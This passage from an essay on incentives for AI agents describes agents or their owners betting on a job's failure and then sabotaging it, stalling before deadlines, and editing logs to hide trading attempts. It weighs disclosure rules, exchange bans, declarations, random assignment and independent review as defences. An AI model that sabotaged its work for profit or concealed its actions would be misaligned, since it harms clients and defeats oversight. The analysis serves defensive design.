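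Switzerland tightened its disclosure rules after investors used derivatives to build hidden stakes in several leading companies. The head of a major Swiss bank resigned over the bank's role in building those stakes. Since late 2007, the rules have required investors to disclose derivative positions of 3% or more. They cover contracts to sell, such as puts, as well as contracts to buy.

The United States has adopted only parts of the idea. Investors who own more than 5% of a company and may want to influence it must describe any derivatives they hold on its shares. Since 2024, funds have also reported how many shares they had lent out and not recalled when they voted. In December 2021 the SEC proposed requiring investors to publicly report large positions in security-based swaps, along with related holdings. These swaps include credit default swaps on a single company, so the reports would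 have helped a company like Windstream find out what Aurelius stood to gain. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Regulators can still look up individual swap trades in confidential databases, but borrowers can't.

These disclosure rules would miss almost every bet in the earlier examples of AI agents. The SEC's proposed threshold for credit default swaps was $150 million, while an agent with a $100 fee might need only $10 of failure contracts. Reports would also often arrive too late, because US investors have five business days to report a 5% stake and an agent can finish a job in minutes. Penalties have been small too. Perry paid $150,000 for reporting late, when the merger was worth $41.7 million to it.

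Disclosure could work better if the people selling failure contracts were told who was doing the job. They would then charge a likely saboteur so much that sabotage would be unprofitable. But the sellers would need to know the buyer's real name, or at least have proof that the buyer has no connection to the work.

### Taking away control

Disclosure doesn't change who has control, so Hu and Black would also let companies change their charters to limit the votes of empty voters. In their example, large shareholders could attest that they aren't empty voters. Hu and Black would put conditions on these charter terms, because managers might otherwise use the terms to silence critics.

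The term's effect depends on whether it covers all empty voters or only those with negative exposure. A term covering all of them would have taken away most of Laxey's votes at British Land, even though Laxey wanted the share price to rise. A term covering only negative exposure would not have affected Laxey, but it might have missed Perry, whose exposure to Mylan was close to zero. The net-short terms in some loans have a similar gap, because a lender that doesn't count as net short can still prefer bankruptcy to a rescue.

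A rule that forbids only negative exposure is too weak for agents. With a $100 fee, an agent that holds 90 failure contracts is still $10 better off if the job succeeds, so it would comply. But it loses its financial incentive to work carefully at just over 20 contracts. A client would do better to forbid any bet on failure. That would be too strict for banks, which have ordinary reasons to hedge their loans, but few agents' owners need to insure a $100 fee.

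The client also has to apply the rule before work starts. A company can easily leave a shareholder's votes out of the count, but removing an agent the day before a job is due may itself make the job late. If the agent had bet on a delay, its bet would then pay off anyway.

### Banning bets by people who control the event

US law already treats control over an event as a reason for caution. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sets out the main provisions in *Prediction Markets* (2026), a notice asking for public comments. One part of the Commodity Exchange Act refers to events "beyond the control of the parties" to a contract. That phrase helps define which contracts the CFTC can review on public-interest grounds, but it doesn't ban insiders from betting. A more direct safeguard allows exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation".

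The exchange makes that judgment first. It can list a contract as soon as one business day after the CFTC receives its certification that the contract complies with the law. Exchanges listed about five event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, and certified about 1,600 in 2025. If every job done by an agent had its own contract, the CFTC could hardly check each one.

In its notice, the CFTC asked how to treat events that a single person or small group controls. Its staff had already raised concerns, in an advisory quoted by InGame, about contracts whose result depends on what one person or a few people do, such as a referee's decisions. They considered contracts on the combined performance of several players over a longer period less open to manipulation. In September 2026, the CFTC warned exchanges about bets on whether someone will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event.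 According to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*, exchanges must deal with the risk of manipulation before they list such bets.

A contract on whether one agent finishes one job has the same weakness, so a regulated exchange would struggle to justify listing it. Leaving it unlisted would protect the client from sabotage for profit on that exchange, but the client would also lose the early warning a market can give. An owner could still use an unregulated market, or bet on something the job affects, such as the client's quarterly shipments.

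The CFTC approved a final rule on event contracts on December 4, 2026, but it deals mainly with a different problem. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) explains that the rule concerns contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful conduct. In 2024 the CFTC proposed banning all such contracts. It will now ask whether each contract involves one of those activities and, if so, whether it is against the public interest. A contract "involves" an activity only if its payout depends on something that happens in that activity.

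By that definition, a contract that pays if a website is late would probably fall outside the rule even if someone committed a crime to delay the site, because the payout depends on the delay, not the crime. The duty to avoid contracts that are easy to manipulate would still apply. Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, had argued in September that the CFTC was misapplying the law and needlessly limiting its own powers.

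### How well have exchanges enforced their bans?

US exchanges have a duty to police their own customers. But according to JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* (2026), the first cases in which an exchange accused its own customers of manipulation involving event contracts came only in February 2026. Kalshi made two such cases public on February 25, alleging that the traders either knew the outcome before they bet or could control it.

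ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes how Kalshi looks for such people. Its staff search social media, employment records and other public information for links between a suspicious bettor and the event. For elections, they compare customers' names with public lists of salaried campaign workers, whom Kalshi bars from betting on elections. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and says it passed that number in the first three months of 2026. It also suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own races, which a candidate could easily lose on purpose.

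Kalshi says its name checks have prevented hundreds of cases of insider trading. Outsiders can't easily verify that figure, and it doesn't show how many insiders bet through a friend. The method would also need changes to work on AI agents, which have no social media history or employment record. The client's files may be the only record linking an agent's owner to a job.

A ban is harder to enforce on Polymarket's blockchain market, where bets come from wallets instead of named accounts. Prosecutors have still charged some people over Polymarket bets. They accused a US special forces soldier of betting on the raid against Nicolás Maduro, and a Google employee of making more than $1 million from inside information about what people were searching for. The soldier pleaded not guilty, and the Google employee hadn't entered a plea when ABC News reported the case.

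These cases show that a wallet doesn't guarantee anonymity, but they involve much larger sums than an agent's owner would need. They also concern what the bettors allegedly knew. The soldier's alleged bet would have paid if the raid succeeded, so it gave him no reason to sabotage the raid.

Federal law also focuses on information. It already forbids members of Congress and federal employees from using nonpublic information from their jobs to trade derivatives for personal gain. Some members of Congress want to ban certain bets regardless of what the bettor knows. The Stop Lawmakers From Predicting Act would bar members from betting on policy and elections (Revell, *New bill would ban lawmakers, their families from betting on prediction markets*, 2026). A House committee approved it five to four on June 24, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Steil, Hinson pass their Stop Lawmakers from Predicting Act through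 committee*, 2026).

*New bill aims to ban stock trading and prediction market betting* (Dawson, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill from Representative Maggie Goodlander that would ban senior officials from trading stocks or betting on prediction markets. In July the House passed a narrower bill that would bar members, their spouses and their dependent children from buying publicly traded stocks, but it doesn't cover prediction market bets (CBS News, *House passes bill to limit stock purchases by members of Congress*, 2026).

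A flat ban on betting is much easier to enforce than a ban on using inside information, because a prosecutor has to prove only that the person made the bet. It suits Congress well because its members are publicly known. Different jobs involve agents with different owners, so a similar ban would have to apply to whoever owns the agents working on a given task. A client could write such a ban into its contracts today by forbidding anyone whose agent works on a project to bet on its outcome.

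### How much can a client find out?

Hu and Hamermesh think it is nearly impossible to work out the full incentives of most large institutional investors. The incentives of an AI agent's owner could be just as hard to work out. Besides bets in hidden wallets, the owner might have ordinary investments that gain when the client does badly.

Suppose the failure of the $50,000 ordering system sends customers to a listed rival and adds $50,000 to the rival's value. If the agent's owner holds 0.05% of the rival's shares, the owner gains $25, which is more than the agent's $20 fee. That owner has negative exposure without placing a bet. Because agents' fees are small compared with the projects they can ruin, a large investment company that runs agents might have negative exposure to many of its own jobs. But the owner in this example would net only $5 from sabotage after losing the fee, which wouldn't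 cover a $10 expected penalty. A client that rejected every owner with negative exposure would therefore turn away many harmless ones.

For shareholder votes, Hu and Hamermesh propose starting with a presumption that investors are disinterested. A challenger could rebut the presumption with public information about an investor's holdings. A court would then examine the investor's interests in full, unless those interests were clearly too small to affect the investor's vote or the overall result. Hu and Hamermesh argue that requiring proof from every investor at the outset would effectively discard decades of precedent that gives weight to shareholder approval.

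A presumption would also save clients a lot of work. If 95% of jobs succeed, a client could investigate owners only after the 5% that fail. But the owners of agents usually publish nothing about their holdings, while large US institutions regularly publish many of their shareholdings. A client would rarely have enough evidence to rebut the presumption, so most saboteurs would be safe.

But clients, unlike courts, can choose whom to hire. For routine work, it seems reasonable to presume that an owner is honest. For a step where one agent could ruin a $50,000 project, the client could reverse the presumption and hire only owners who open their accounts to an auditor. Even then, an owner can't prove that they have no accounts beyond the ones they disclose.

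The agent itself is easier to check than a person. It has no private phone and no spouse who could place a bet for it. If its software can't reach a market, it can't trade, and a full log of its actions will show whether it tried. But these advantages depend on who controls the software, because an owner who runs an agent on their own computers can edit the logs before the client sees them.

### What an operator can do

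The organisation that runs a project (the operator) can act without new laws. Reid and colleagues explain that its powers depend on where the agents work. If one organisation governs every agent, it can impose any controls it likes. If several organisations share a platform, they have to agree on rules. The open internet has no central authority, so the operator has to rely on public infrastructure.

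The simplest measure is to give agents no trading access while they work on a task. A language model can act only through the software around it, so the operator can leave out trading accounts, wallets and unrestricted web access, or require human approval for payments. This prevents an agent from betting on its own initiative, so nobody has to detect or punish such bets. The owner can still bet, however, and the measure works fully only if the operator controls the agent's software. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether such limits reduce sabotage.

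An operator can also ask owners to declare that neither they nor their affiliates would gain if the task failed. A dishonest owner can lie, but the operator can then punish the lie without having to prove sabotage. Suppose the operator discovers one in five false declarations and the penalty is $1,000. In the base example, sabotage already costs the agent $180 on average, made up of $90 of its fee and $90 in effort and other penalties. The extra expected penalty of $200 raises the threshold for profitable sabotage from 200 contracts to 423, which cost about $21. The declaration can therefore deter small bets but not large ones. Net-short terms also rely on declarations, and there is little evidence on how well those work.

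Both declarations and penalties require an owner the operator can find, so an agent's identity has to lead to a person or company that a court can reach. A blockchain identity with good reviews isn't enough, because its owner can abandon it after one profitable failure. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

From January 29, 2027, a new CFTC rule will require exchanges to collect identity data on people who trade event contracts (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). An operator could send an exchange the names of the owners on a project, and the exchange could flag their bets, much as Kalshi already does with campaign workers. The operator would not need to see anyone's full portfolio. This would catch an owner who bets in their own name on a regulated exchange, but not one who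 bets through a friend's account or an anonymous wallet, or who holds shares in a rival.

Random assignment makes it risky to buy a position before getting the job. Suppose failure contracts in the base example cost 7 cents each, although honest work fails only 5% of the time. If sabotage costs $180, as it does without the declaration, a saboteur who is certain to get the job needs 205 contracts to profit. If the operator picks at random from 20 agents with different owners, the saboteur needs 361 contracts to profit on average, because another agent will usually get the job and do it honestly, and the saboteur then loses an average of 2 cents per contract. With 50 agents, no number of contracts is enough, because these losses outweigh the expected gain from the small chance of getting the job.

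This depends on the contracts being overpriced. At 5 cents, a saboteur who bought early would break even on average when someone else got the job. An owner who runs 30 of the 50 agents would also get the job 60% of the time. And random assignment doesn't help if the agent or its owner can buy the contracts afterwards, so the operator would have to assign the work late or keep the assignment secret from the owner. No one seems to have tested this against agents with outside bets.

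Independent review protects the project even if the operator knows nothing about anyone's bets. In the five-agent example, one reviewer who catches and repairs 80% of deliberate faults raises the threshold for sabotage from 31 contracts to 73. A second reviewer who independently catches 80% of the rest raises it to 284, which cost $14.20 at 5 cents each. With both reviewers, sabotage increases the chance of failure only from 5% to 8.8%, so buying contracts and then sabotaging the project loses money whenever the average price is above 8.8 cents. In a thin market, a large order could easily push the price past that.

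There is some evidence that review works, but not that it works against saboteurs with bets. In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. A carefully planted fault is probably harder to spot. Two reviewers that run the same model may also miss the same faults, in which case the second adds very little. A reviewer might have a stake in failure and reject good work, so the operator needs a way to get another opinion.

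Review can't recover lost time, so it offers little protection against an agent that stops working before a deadline. For critical steps, the operator can give the same task to a second agent with a different owner and use the first result that passes review. In the five-agent example, this would add $20 per duplicated step to the cost of a $50,000 project.
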